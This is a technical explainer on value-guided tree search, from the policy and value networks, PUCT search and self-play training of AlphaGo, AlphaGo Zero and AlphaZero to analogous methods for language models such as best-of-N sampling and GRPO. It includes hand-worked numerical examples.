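# Value-guided tree search and training policies on its results: from AlphaGo to language models

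## Policies, value estimates and search

In value-guided tree search, a computer program chooses an action by looking ahead. It follows many possible continuations, uses a learned estimate of how each will turn out, and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. The method became famous through AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go from the London laboratory DeepMind. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human players, by four games to one. According to Plaat (2026) in *Learning to Play*, experts at the time thought even grandmaster-level play was at least ten years away. In AlphaGo's successors, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, search also produced the training data. A neural network proposed moves, the search picked better ones, and DeepMind trained the network to propose the moves the search had picked. The next search then used the improved network. Researchers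 have since tried the same loop with language models, which write text piece by piece. They have mostly used tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

### Go in the terms of reinforcement learning

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A *state* is everything that bears on the rest of the game: the stones on the board, whose turn it is, and enough of the history to apply the rule against repeating a position. An *action* is a legal move. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) defines the *reward* for AlphaGo as zero on every turn until the game ends, then +1 for the winner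 and −1 for the loser.

A *policy* assigns a probability to each legal move in a given state. It might give 40 percent to a move in one corner, 25 percent to another, and almost nothing to most other moves. Here, the term means this distribution alone, without looking ahead.

The *value* of a state is the average reward a player can expect if both sides choose their remaining moves from some policy p. It is written v(s) = E[z | s, p], where z is the final result. On a scale from −1 to +1, a value of 0.2 means a 60 percent chance of winning. The value depends on p because a player might win from the same position nine times in ten when both sides are professionals, but only half the time when both are beginners. The rules of the game alone determine a state's value under perfect play by both sides, but nobody knows that value for most Go positions. A program instead has a *value estimate*,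 which is a learned prediction of the final result from an unfinished game.

### Too many games to search

In principle, a program could find the best move without learning. It could list every legal move, every reply to it, and so on to the end of every possible game, and mark each final position as won or lost. It could then work backwards, keeping the best move for whichever player is to move at each position. This procedure is called minimax search, and the branching diagram of moves and replies is called the search tree.

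The tree for a game with about b legal moves per position and a length of about d moves contains roughly b^d sequences of moves. Silver and colleagues give b ≈ 35 and d ≈ 80 for chess, and b ≈ 250 and d ≈ 150 for Go. These values give about 10^123 sequences for chess and 10^360 for Go, too many to search exhaustively even with much faster computers.

A policy narrows the tree, because the program can concentrate on the moves to which the policy gives a high probability. A value estimate shortens it, because the program can stop after a few moves and use the estimate instead of searching further. In Go, either one alone leaves too many sequences to search. If a policy leaves five moves to consider in each position, playing them out to move 150 still makes about 10^105 sequences. If a value estimate lets the program stop after six moves, but it has to try all 250 moves each time, there are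 about 240 trillion. Using both leaves 5^6, or 15,625, sequences, which a computer can search very quickly. The result depends on the accuracy of both approximations, so the search can go wrong if the policy gives the winning move next to no probability or the value estimate misjudges the position where the search stops.

The strong chess programs of the twentieth century, including Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, paired search with a handwritten evaluation function. Nobody managed to write a good one for Go, and this was as much of an obstacle as the size of the search tree. Coulom, in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, pointed to 9-by-9 Go, which has fewer legal positions than chess and about as many moves per position. Chess methods still failed to beat experienced humans at it. A chess program can search until it reaches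 a quiet position, with no captures pending, before it evaluates, but Go positions are seldom quiet.

A program without an evaluation function can use *rollouts* instead. In a rollout, it plays on from the position to the end of the game, choosing moves quickly from some policy, and records who wins. A single rollout provides almost no evidence, but the average of many estimates the position's value under that policy. The method requires no knowledge of Go beyond the rules.

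### Policy iteration

Rollouts alone can also improve a policy. Suppose that in some position a policy plays move A 70 percent of the time and move B 30 percent. A program tries each move many times, letting the same policy finish the game, and finds that A wins 45 percent of the rollouts and B wins 60 percent. The old policy therefore wins 49.5 percent of the time from this position. A new policy that always plays B there but is otherwise the same wins 60 percent.

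*Policy iteration* evaluates the current policy, switches in every state to the action that came out best, and repeats. The repetition is necessary because the measured values describe the old policy. A move that looked poor under that policy may turn out well if the new policy follows it up better. The procedure is guaranteed to reach the best possible policy when the program can keep a separate table entry for every state and the environment is fixed rather than an adapting opponent. Go has far too many states for a table, so a neural network has to generalize from the positions it has seen, and the guarantee no longer holds.

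Tesauro and Galperin (1996), in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, measured how much a single round of policy improvement could strengthen backgammon players. They tested the players against TD-Gammon. Tesauro reported in *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* that this neural network learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself from random starting weights and, with some hand-made features, came close to the best humans. One of the weak players, a small network that Tesauro and Galperin rated a bad intermediate, lost to TD-Gammon by an average of 0.52 points a game. When the same network, unchanged, chose each move by rollouts, playing both sides to the end of the game, it was about level with TD-Gammon, losing by 0.01 points. They estimated that each rollout decision took as much computation as about a million decisions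 by the underlying player, and ran the rollouts on a parallel supercomputer.

Larger networks were too slow to play rollouts to the end of the game, so Tesauro and Galperin stopped them after 7 or 11 steps and used the network's estimate of the position reached. For a network with ten hidden units, the average error per move fell from 0.0152 points to 0.0032. They guessed that the world's best humans would score 0.005 to 0.006 on the same test. They were using a value estimate to shorten a search twenty years before AlphaGo. They also proposed training the network on the rollout results, so that the search would improve the estimates it relied on, but left this as future work.

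### From random playouts to AlphaZero

Plain rollouts use as much computation on hopeless moves as on good ones. In 2006 Coulom combined them with a growing tree, so that each new random game started down the branches where earlier games had gone well. This method, *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), grows a tree one path at a time and uses the average results of earlier paths to direct later ones. A *simulation* is one pass from the current position to a new leaf and back up the tree with the leaf's value. Coulom's program Crazy Stone won a 9-by-9 Go tournament, though he attributed much of that to luck, and he thought searching the whole board was unreasonable for full-size Go.

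The same year, Kocsis and Szepesvári gave the method a theoretical basis in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*. They treated every position in the tree as a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, where a player must divide coins between the machine that has paid best and machines not yet tried often enough. Their rule, UCT, adds a bonus to each move's average result, and the bonus is large for moves with few trials. They proved that the chance of choosing a wrong move at the root shrinks to zero as the number of simulations grows. Programs built on MCTS reached strong amateur level at Go and stayed there for years.

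AlphaGo added a deep policy network and a deep value network to this search. The policy network first learned to predict expert moves from 30 million positions from human games, and the value network learned to predict the winner. AlphaGo still combined the value estimates with rollouts. In October 2015 it beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, the first win by a program over a professional on the full board without a handicap.

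AlphaGo Zero dropped both the human games and the rollouts. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started with a single network with random weights and let it play itself, using MCTS to choose each move. They trained it to match the search's move probabilities and to predict the winner. They describe this as approximate policy iteration, in which tree search improves the policy and the results of games played with search are used to evaluate it. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

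AlphaZero applied the method to chess and shogi, with almost no changes between games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (preprint 2017, journal version 2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against the chess program Stockfish. It examined about 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, which suggests how much a good policy and value estimate can reduce the search needed.

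Comparisons between such programs use *Elo ratings*, a scale of playing strength borrowed from chess. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. A player rated 200 points above another is expected to win about 75 percent of their games, or three wins per loss. Each further 200 points roughly triples those odds, so a gap of 400 points means roughly nine or ten wins per loss and 600 points close to thirty. In DeepMind's tournament, the version that played Fan Hui was rated 3,144, the version that beat Lee Sedol 3,739, and AlphaGo Zero 5,185. Rating gaps in different games are not directly comparable. Strong chess programs, for example, often draw, which brings their ratings closer together.

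### The same terms for text

These terms apply to language models with little adjustment. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far. An action is the next token, a word or part of a word from a fixed list, though researchers sometimes treat a whole line or reasoning step as one action to keep the tree smaller. The model is already a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. In a rollout, the model continues writing until its answer is complete. A value estimate predicts, from unfinished text, the reward that the finished answer will earn.

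The reward is harder to obtain for language than for Go, where the rules determine the winner. No such rules determine whether an essay is good, so work on search in language relies on tasks with a *verifier*, a program that checks a finished answer. For a mathematics problem, the verifier may simply compare the final number with the known solution, so it also accepts a correct number reached by bad reasoning. A proof checker is stricter because it tests every step.

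Two simple methods choose among sampled answers without building a tree. *Best-of-N* samples N complete answers and keeps the one scored highest. If a model solves a problem in 20 percent of independent attempts, at least one of ten attempts will be right 89 percent of the time, and a scorer that never errs will find it. *Majority voting* needs no scorer and takes the most common final answer. It works when the wrong answers are spread across many different answers. If 20 percent of samples give the right answer and 30 percent give the same wrong one, taking more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Neither method changes the model or requires evaluating partial answers, so both are natural baselines for any tree search that does evaluate them.

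*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) changes the model. The model writes answers to problems, a verifier marks them, and training makes the kind of answer that passed more likely. A widely used algorithm for this is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for its mathematics model DeepSeekMath. Earlier algorithms of this family trained a value network alongside the policy. GRPO has none, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out what takes its place. The model answers the same problem several times, each answer gets 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not, and the algorithm computes for each answer an *advantage*:

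advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage, lowers the probability of the others, and limits how much the policy can change.

If two of six answers to a problem are correct, the mean reward is 1/3 and the standard deviation is about 0.47. GRPO then gives each correct answer an advantage of about +1.41 and each wrong one about −0.71. The mean is an estimate, from six rollouts, of the value of a single state, the problem before the model has written anything. GRPO doesn't estimate the value of later states, so every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including the sensible early steps of an answer that went wrong in its last line.

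Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of raising a correct answer's advantage to about +2.24 when it is the only correct one in six. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. It also notes a proposal to drop the division, which would give less weight to rare successes on hard problems.

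Now suppose that none of the six answers is correct. Every reward is 0, so the mean and every advantage are also 0, and the model learns nothing from its six attempts. The advantages are also all 0 when all six answers are correct. *RePO* (2025), a paper on reusing earlier samples in GRPO training, lists this among GRPO's main limitations, most visible on problems that are much too easy or much too hard for the current policy.

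## How tree search uses the two networks to choose a move

AlphaGo Zero's search is the easiest to follow because it has few parts, and AlphaZero kept nearly all of them. The search needs only the rules of the game and one neural network, which provides both the policy and the value estimate.

At the start, the search tree contains only the current position, called the root. For every move a in every position s in the tree, the program stores four numbers:

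- P(s, a), the *prior*, which is the probability the policy gives to the move;
- N(s, a), the visit count, which is how many simulations have passed through the move;
- W(s, a), the sum of the evaluations those simulations brought back;
- Q(s, a), the average evaluation, which is W(s, a) divided by N(s, a).

### One simulation

A simulation starts at the root and moves down the tree. In each position, it takes the move with the highest score under a rule called PUCT:

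score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

The sum runs over all legal moves b in the position, so it equals the number of simulations that have already continued from that position. The exploration constant c is a positive number that the programmers choose. Everything after the plus sign is the exploration bonus. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the bonus as two forces, with the prior pulling the search towards moves to which the policy gives high probability and the visit count pushing it towards moves it hasn't tried.

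Eventually the simulation reaches a position that is not in the tree. The program adds this position to the tree and runs the neural network on it once. The network's move probabilities become the priors of the moves from that position, and each move's visit count, total and average start at 0. The program uses the network's other output, the value v, as the result of the simulation. If the game is over in the new position, the program uses the outcome under the rules instead.

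The program carries v back up the path. For each move, it adds 1 to N and v to W, then recomputes Q. The sign of v changes at every level because a position that is good for one player is equally bad for the other. If a position is worth 0.4 to the player to move, the program adds −0.4 to W for the opponent's move that led there.

The average Q therefore changes as the tree below a move grows. Suppose the network first values a move at 0.5, and later simulations explore two replies by the opponent, one worth 0.6 to the first player and the other −0.2. The search chooses the opponent's replies by the same PUCT rule, applied from the opponent's side, so most simulations go to the second reply. If nine out of ten do, the ten simulations average −0.12, and the move now looks slightly bad. A minimax search would value the move at −0.2, the result of the opponent's best reply. Silver and colleagues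 argue in the AlphaZero paper that averaging suits neural networks better because their errors tend to cancel out over many positions.

An untried move starts with a value of 0, which stands for an even game on a scale from −1 to +1. When a player is losing, every move tried so far has a negative average, so untried moves look better and the search spreads across more moves. When the player is winning, untried moves look worse, and the search stays with moves it has already tried.

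Players can often reach the same position by different orders of moves, and a tree then stores the position more than once. A program can merge the copies, but according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, programs in this family usually keep the plain tree because it makes the backup simpler and the visit counts consistent. The larger version of AlphaGo Zero, which trained for 40 days, did use a table of positions it had already reached.

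### Eight simulations by hand

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the policy network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose also that every simulation through A returns a value of 0.1, every one through B returns 0.5, and every one through C returns 0.0. In a real search, these values would vary as the tree grew. The exploration constant is 1. The position's visit count starts at 1 because, at 0, all three exploration bonuses would be 0 and the moves would tie for first choice.

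In the first simulation, A scores 0 + 0.6 × √1 / 1 = 0.6, B scores 0.3 and C scores 0.1, so the search visits A and gets a value of 0.1. In the second, the position's visit count is 2, so A scores 0.1 + 0.6 × √2 / 2 = 0.524 and B scores 0.3 × √2 = 0.424. The search visits A again. After these two visits, A's bonus has shrunk enough for B to score higher.

| Simulation | Position's count | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move visited |
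|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | A |
| 2 | 2 | 0.524 | 0.424 | 0.141 | A |
| 3 | 3 | 0.446 | 0.520 | 0.173 | B |
| 4 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.200 | B |
| 5 | 5 | 0.547 | 0.724 | 0.224 | B |
| 6 | 6 | 0.590 | 0.684 | 0.245 | B |
| 7 | 7 | 0.629 | 0.659 | 0.265 | B |
| 8 | 8 | 0.666 | 0.641 | 0.283 | A |

The first visit to B returns a value of 0.5, and B's score rises to 0.8. B's score then falls with each further visit, while A's score rises slowly because the position's visit count keeps growing. On the eighth simulation A has the higher score again, although its average value is still only 0.1.

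The final visit counts are 3 for A, 5 for B and 0 for C. Picking moves with the policy's probabilities gives an expected value of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.0 = 0.21. Picking them in proportion to the visit counts gives 3/8 × 0.1 + 5/8 × 0.5 = 0.35, so the search has improved on the policy if the evaluations are right. If the network was wrong to rate B above A, the search has moved probability to a worse move.

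With the same evaluations, the search first visits C on the 33rd simulation. By then A has 7 visits and B has 25, and choosing by visit counts would give an expected value of about 0.41. A move with a low prior can thus go unvisited for many simulations, even when there are only three moves.

### Why the bonus fades

Early in a search, a move's average is based on only one or two evaluations, and the prior is often the better guide. After hundreds of simulations, the average carries much more information, so the prior should matter less. PUCT reduces the prior's influence because the visit count in the denominator grows faster than the square root in the numerator. With c = 1, a move with a prior of 0.5 that receives half of all simulations has a bonus of about 0.098 after 100 simulations and about 0.010 after 10,000. By then, a difference of a few hundredths between two moves' averages outweighs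 the bonus.

As long as the search does not visit a move, the denominator in that move's bonus stays the same and the bonus keeps growing. With enough simulations, the search will therefore try every move with a prior above zero, but this may take far more simulations than it has time to run.

UCT, the older rule from 2006, has no prior. It gives all untried moves in a position the same bonus, so in Go it has no grounds for trying one of 250 moves before another. Weichart (2025), in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, compares the two bonuses, writing N for the position's count and n for the move's:

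UCT: c · √(log N / (1 + n))

PUCT: c · P · √N / (1 + n)

For the same number of visits to the position, a move with 99 visits gets a tenth of an untried move's bonus under UCT and, with equal priors, a hundredth under PUCT. PUCT also pushes the search back toward neglected moves more strongly, because an untried move's bonus grows tenfold between 100 and 10,000 simulations, compared with about 40 percent under UCT.

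DeepMind adapted PUCT from a 2011 algorithm that Christopher Rosin had analyzed theoretically, but changed the formula. Weichart notes that nobody has published a complete proof deriving the new formula from the old one, and that researchers generally assume DeepMind found it by experiment. In 2020, Grill and colleagues partly justified the new formula by showing that each move's share of the visits roughly matches the probability it would get if the probabilities were chosen to maximize expected value minus a penalty for departing from the prior. The penalty's weight is c · √N / (number of moves + N), where N here is the number of simulations, so it shrinks as the search goes on. After eight simulations in the example above, the optimal probabilities are about 30 percent for A, 66 percent for B and 4 percent for C, while the shares of visits are 37.5, 62.5 and 0 percent.

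PUCT is still the standard rule, with small variations. In MuZero, a later DeepMind program that learns its own model of the game instead of using the rules, the exploration constant rises slowly with the number of simulations, N. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) gives it as 1.25 + log((N + 19,653) / 19,652). The constant is about 1.29 at 800 simulations and 5.2 at a million, so the change matters only in very long searches. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) uses the same formula with 2.5 in place of 1.25, to fit a wider range of values.

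PUCT does not account for how much the evaluations in a move's average vary. Two moves can both average 0.2 after 50 visits, one with steady results and the other with results that swing between winning and losing, and PUCT treats them alike. Weichart derived versions that give the second move a larger bonus, and reported that they matched or beat their standard counterparts on several benchmarks without extra computation.

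### Noise at the root

A program that trains on its own games has a particular problem with low priors. If the policy gives a good move almost no probability, the search never visits the move and the program never learns that it is good. AlphaGo Zero therefore mixes random noise into the priors at the root in each self-play search:

P(s, a) = 0.75 · p_a + 0.25 · η_a

Here p_a is the network's probability for the move, and η_a is the move's share of the noise. The shares come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. A larger value of its parameter α spreads the noise more evenly across the moves. AlphaGo Zero uses α = 0.03, so a few moves get most of the noise, and these moves change from one search to the next. AlphaZero uses 0.03 for Go, 0.15 for shogi and 0.3 for chess, because games with fewer legal moves need a larger α for a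 similar effect.

If a move with a prior of 0.001 receives a fifth of the noise, its prior rises to about 0.051. In a search of 1,600 simulations with c = 1, the move's bonus before its first visit can then reach about 2, instead of 0.04 without the noise. Because average values lie between −1 and +1, the search will almost certainly try the move.

The noise changes only the priors, so the search still favors better moves once it has evaluated the bad ones. Suppose that in the three-move example all the noise goes to C. The priors become 0.45, 0.225 and 0.325, and the search visits C on the second simulation, where it gets a value of 0.0. After eight simulations the visit counts are 2, 5 and 1, so B still has the most visits and the noise has diverted one simulation to C.

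### From visit counts to a move

When the simulations are finished, AlphaGo Zero turns the visit counts at the root into probabilities:

π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(b)^(1/τ)

The *temperature* τ controls how strongly the program favors the most visited move. At τ = 1, the probabilities are proportional to the visit counts, so counts of 3, 5 and 0 for moves A, B and C give 37.5, 62.5 and 0 percent. At τ = 0.5, they become about 26, 74 and 0 percent. As τ approaches 0, the probability of B approaches 100 percent. C has zero probability at every temperature because it has no visits.

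In its self-play games, AlphaGo Zero used τ = 1 for the first 30 moves, so that the games would differ from one another, and then a temperature close to 0. AlphaZero chose in proportion to the counts during training and always played the most visited move in matches. (Gumbel search, a later variant, samples several root moves at the start and discards the weaker half in rounds.)

Silver and colleagues had the 2016 AlphaGo play the most visited move, rather than the one with the highest average evaluation, because visit counts are less sensitive to outliers. A move with one visit and a lucky evaluation of 0.9 would have a higher average than a move that averaged 0.5 over a thousand visits. A high visit count is harder to get by luck, because the search keeps returning to a move only while its average stays high. If the most visited move did not also have the highest average, the match version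 searched for longer.

Once both players have moved, the position on the board is often already in the tree. The program then makes it the new root, keeps everything below it, including the counts and averages, and discards the rest.

### The search in the 2016 AlphaGo

The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui used the same cycle, but its policy and value networks were separate, and a third model, the rollout policy, played games out to the end. The rollout policy chose moves using small patterns of stones and a few hand-coded features. It took 2 microseconds to choose a move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network, but it was much less accurate. It predicted the human expert's move in 24.2 percent of positions, compared with 57.0 percent for the best version of the policy network.

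AlphaGo evaluated each new leaf in two ways. The value network gave an estimate v, and the rollout policy played the game out once for a result z of +1 or −1. The search combined them as

V = (1 − λ) · v + λ · z

with λ = 0.5. If the value network gave 0.3 and the rollout ended in a loss, the leaf's value was 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.35.

DeepMind had two policy networks that could supply the priors. One imitated human experts, and the other started as a copy of it and improved through reinforcement learning until it won more than 80 percent of games between the two. The search played better with the weaker, human-trained network. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because human players spread their choices over several promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. In a search, the policy only has to include the right move among the candidates,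 because the evaluations can then pick it out. The value network, however, led to better play when it was trained on the stronger policy's games than on the weaker one's.

The networks were slow, so AlphaGo limited how often it ran them. It added a position to the tree only after about 40 visits, and adjusted this threshold so that the graphics processors (GPUs) could keep up. Until the policy network had evaluated a new position, a fast pattern-based model called the tree policy supplied temporary priors. The single-machine version ran 40 simulations in parallel. To keep them from all following the same path, the program temporarily recorded three losses for each move that a running simulation had taken, which made the others less likely to choose it. It removed these "virtual losses" when the real result arrived.

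### What each part contributed

DeepMind tested how much each part contributed by removing the parts in every combination and playing the resulting programs against each other and against other Go programs. Each program had 5 seconds per move on one machine with 48 processors and 8 GPUs.

| Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 2,890 |
| yes | no | yes | 2,416 |
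| yes | yes | no | 2,177 |
| no | yes | yes | 2,077 |
| no | yes | no | 1,655 |
| yes, without search | no | no | 1,517 |
| no | no | yes | 1,457 |

Crazy Stone, the strongest of the other programs, was rated 1,929. Removing the policy network lowered the full program's rating by 813 points, removing the rollouts lowered it by 713, and removing the value network lowered it by 474. The full program won 95 percent of its games against the version without a value network and 99 percent against the version without rollouts. Silver and colleagues explain that the two evaluations complement each other because the value network estimates the outcome of games between strong players, while the rollouts give the exact result of games between weak players.

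Every version in the table had priors, because those without a policy network kept the temporary ones from the tree policy. The 813 points are therefore the gain from using good priors instead of crude ones.

The ratings also make rollouts look better than the direct games do. With the policy network in both programs, the version with rollouts is rated 239 points above the version with the value network, so it should win about 80 percent of the games between them. It won 61 percent (margin of error 52 to 69). Its rating came more from games against other opponents. For example, it beat Crazy Stone in 98 percent of games, while the version with the value network won 74 percent.

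More hardware helped too, with diminishing returns. At 2 seconds per move, going from 1 to 40 parallel search threads raised the rating from 2,203 to 2,890. A version running on many machines, with 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs, reached 3,140. Increasing the hardware to 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs added only 28 points.

### What AlphaGo Zero removed

AlphaGo Zero dropped rollouts and relied on the value estimate alone, although on the 2016 figures removing rollouts hurt more than removing the value network. It also dropped the tree policy and the waiting period for new positions, so every simulation ended with one run of the network and one new position in the tree. Each simulation paused while the network ran. The program ran simulations in parallel, with virtual loss, and passed positions to the network eight at a time. It rotated or mirrored each board at random before evaluating it,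 so that any bias in the network toward one orientation would average out. AlphaZero left this step out because chess and shogi lack the symmetries of Go.

Combining the policy and value networks into one saved computation, because a single run produced both outputs. Silver and colleagues trained joint and separate networks on the same games and tested each with the same search. The joint network predicted moves slightly less accurately but game results more accurately, and playing strength rose by about 600 Elo points. They attribute part of this gain to speed, and more of it to the network having to learn features that served both purposes. Replacing the older network design with a residual network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input, raised playing strength by about another 600 points.

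In self-play, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 400 milliseconds. AlphaZero ran 800, which took 200 milliseconds in Go, 80 in shogi and 40 in chess. In matches, AlphaGo Zero ran on a single machine with four of Google's TPU chips, while the version that beat Lee Sedol had used 48 TPUs across many machines.

The closest test of dropping rollouts is AlphaGo Zero's match against AlphaGo Master, which AlphaGo Zero won 89 games to 11. Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017, used the same kind of network and training algorithm but kept the rollouts. It had also started from human games and used hand-designed input features, so the match can't isolate the effect of the rollouts. The match does show that a program could reach that level using only its network to evaluate unfinished games.

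## Training the policy on the search results

In the three-move example, the policy gave move B a probability of 30 percent, and after eight simulations B had 62.5 percent of the visits. During a match, a program uses such a result mainly to pick its move. DeepMind also used such results as training examples for AlphaGo Zero, training the network to give a move like B a higher probability before any search, so that the next search from a similar position would start from a better policy.

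### The self-play loop

AlphaGo Zero's training ran three processes in parallel. One played games, one trained the network on those games, and one checked whether the newly trained network was stronger.

In self-play, the strongest network so far played both sides, running a search for every move. At each turn the program stored the position s and the search probabilities π, which come from the visit counts. After the game, it added the result z, which was +1 if the player to move at s won and −1 if that player lost. To save computation, a player resigned when the search estimated its value to be below a threshold. The program disabled resignation in 10 percent of games. It used these games to measure how often a player would have resigned a game it could still win, and adjusted the threshold to keep that share below 5 percent.

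Each training step adjusted the network's weights using a random batch of 2,048 positions from the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 steps, the new network played 400 games against the strongest one so far and replaced it if it won more than 55 percent. An equally strong network would pass this test by luck about 2 percent of the time. Whichever network was kept then generated the next 25,000 games. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) reports that each round improved the program only slightly, but better play also produced better training data for the next round.

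Parts of this loop were older. In 2014, Guo and colleagues trained a network to imitate tree search on Atari video games. Silver and colleagues point out that this search did not use the trained network, so it could not improve from one round to the next. Tesauro and Galperin's 1996 proposal for backgammon would have used the trained network in the next round of search.

### The loss, term by term

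Training reduces a number called the loss. If the network gives a stored position the move probabilities p and the value estimate v, the loss is

l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) · log p(a) + c · ‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value estimate. If v is 0.3 and the player to move wins, the error is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. If the player loses, it is (−1 − 0.3)² = 1.69. Over many similar positions, the average error is smallest when v equals the average result, which is 0.3 if the player to move wins 65 percent of the games.

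The second term is the cross-entropy between the search probabilities and the network's. It is large when the network gives a low probability to a move that received many visits. In the example, the network's probabilities for A, B and C are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the target is 0.375, 0.625 and 0. The cross-entropy is −(0.375 · log 0.6 + 0.625 · log 0.3), or about 0.94 with natural logarithms. If the network matched the target exactly, the cross-entropy would be about 0.66, the lowest value possible for this target. The minimum is above zero because the search divided its visits between two moves.

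The last term is the sum of the squares of the network's weights, θ, multiplied by c = 0.0001. It pulls the weights toward zero, which makes the network less likely to memorize individual positions. The first two terms count equally, which Silver and colleagues consider reasonable because every result is +1 or −1.

The network computes a raw score, or *logit*, for each move and then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. For each logit, the gradient of the cross-entropy is p(a) − π(a). In the example, the gradients are:

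- A: 0.6 − 0.375 = 0.225
- B: 0.3 − 0.625 = −0.325
- C: 0.1 − 0 = 0.1

Training moves each logit in the opposite direction to its gradient, so it lowers the logits of A and C and raises that of B. Subtracting the full gradients from the logits would change the probabilities to about 49, 42 and 9 percent. With the evaluations in the example, the policy's expected value without any search would rise from 0.21 to 0.26. Real training takes much smaller steps. It also changes weights that the network uses in every position, so training on one position affects the network's choices in others.

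C's target is 0 only because the search never visited it. The loss doesn't distinguish moves the search tried and rejected from moves it never tried, so C's probability falls either way. The random noise at the root makes the search more likely to try moves like C, but it also affects the target. When all the noise went to C in the earlier example, the visit counts were 2, 5 and 1. C's target is then 0.125, slightly above its probability of 0.1, so training makes C more likely even though it has the lowest evaluation of the three. With 1,600 simulations instead of eight, one such visit hardly affects the target.

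### Learning from the result alone

The 2016 AlphaGo had improved its policy network with REINFORCE, an older *policy gradient* algorithm. The network plays games without search, and training then makes the winner's moves more likely and the loser's moves less likely. For a move a in a game with result z, the loss is −z · log p(a). The table gives the gradients for the same three-move position. A negative gradient means that training increases the move's logit.

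| What training uses | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit counts of 3, 5 and 0 | +0.225 | −0.325 | +0.1 |
| Policy played A and won | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Policy played A and lost | +0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Policy played B and won | +0.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Policy played B and lost | −0.6 | +0.7 | −0.1 |

Suppose the values 0.1, 0.5 and 0.0 are the true average results, so A wins 55 percent of games, B 75 percent and C 50 percent. In 1,000 games, the policy plays A 600 times and wins 330 of them. Each of those wins raises A and lowers B, although B is the better move. The 75 games that the policy loses with B do the same. So 405 updates go in the wrong direction and 495 in the right one, while the 100 games with C move A and B together. The average gradient over all the games is 0.066 for A, −0.087 for B and 0.021 for C. It has the same signs as the gradient from the search, but a program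 needs many games to distinguish the average from the noise.

A policy gradient also applies one result to every move in the game, so the winner's blunders become more likely along with its good moves. GRPO has the same problem with the steps of a language model's answer.

The visit counts compare moves within one position, so they can favor B over A before the game ends. However, each target takes 1,600 simulations to compute, and if the value estimates are wrong, the target may be wrong too. A policy gradient uses real results and does not depend on value estimates in this way. In AlphaGo Zero, real results affect the policy only indirectly, by changing the value estimates, which then change the visit counts in later searches.

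### The two AlphaGo Zero runs

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days and trained on 700,000 batches, or about 1.4 billion positions counting repeats. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, which DeepMind had trained over several months. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the time limits used in Lee Sedol's match. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero's strength rose smoothly, without the swings and forgetting they expected from earlier work on self-play.

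DeepMind published games from different stages of this run. After 3 hours the program concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. After 19 hours it showed a grasp of territory and of which groups of stones could survive. It was slow to learn *ladders*, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, although human players learn them early. It found common human corner sequences by itself, and later preferred some variations that professionals had not known.

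The second run used a network twice as deep and lasted 40 days, with 29 million games and 3.1 million batches. This version beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games from the online Go server KGS, using the move the human played in each position as the policy target. This network predicted both the moves and the results of professional games better than the self-trained one, and at first it also played better. Within 24 hours of self-play training, however, AlphaGo Zero was beating it. Accuracy in predicting professionals' moves is therefore a poor measure of strength at this level, since a network loses accuracy whenever it prefers a better move than the professional's. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from better moves and how much from the form of the target, because a human game provides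 one move per position and a search provides a distribution over many.

### Chess, shogi and a learned model

AlphaZero simplified the loop by dropping the 400-game test and always generating games with the latest network. It also predicted the expected result instead of the probability of winning, because chess and shogi games can end in draws, which count as z = 0. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it did not add rotated and mirrored copies of positions to the training data.

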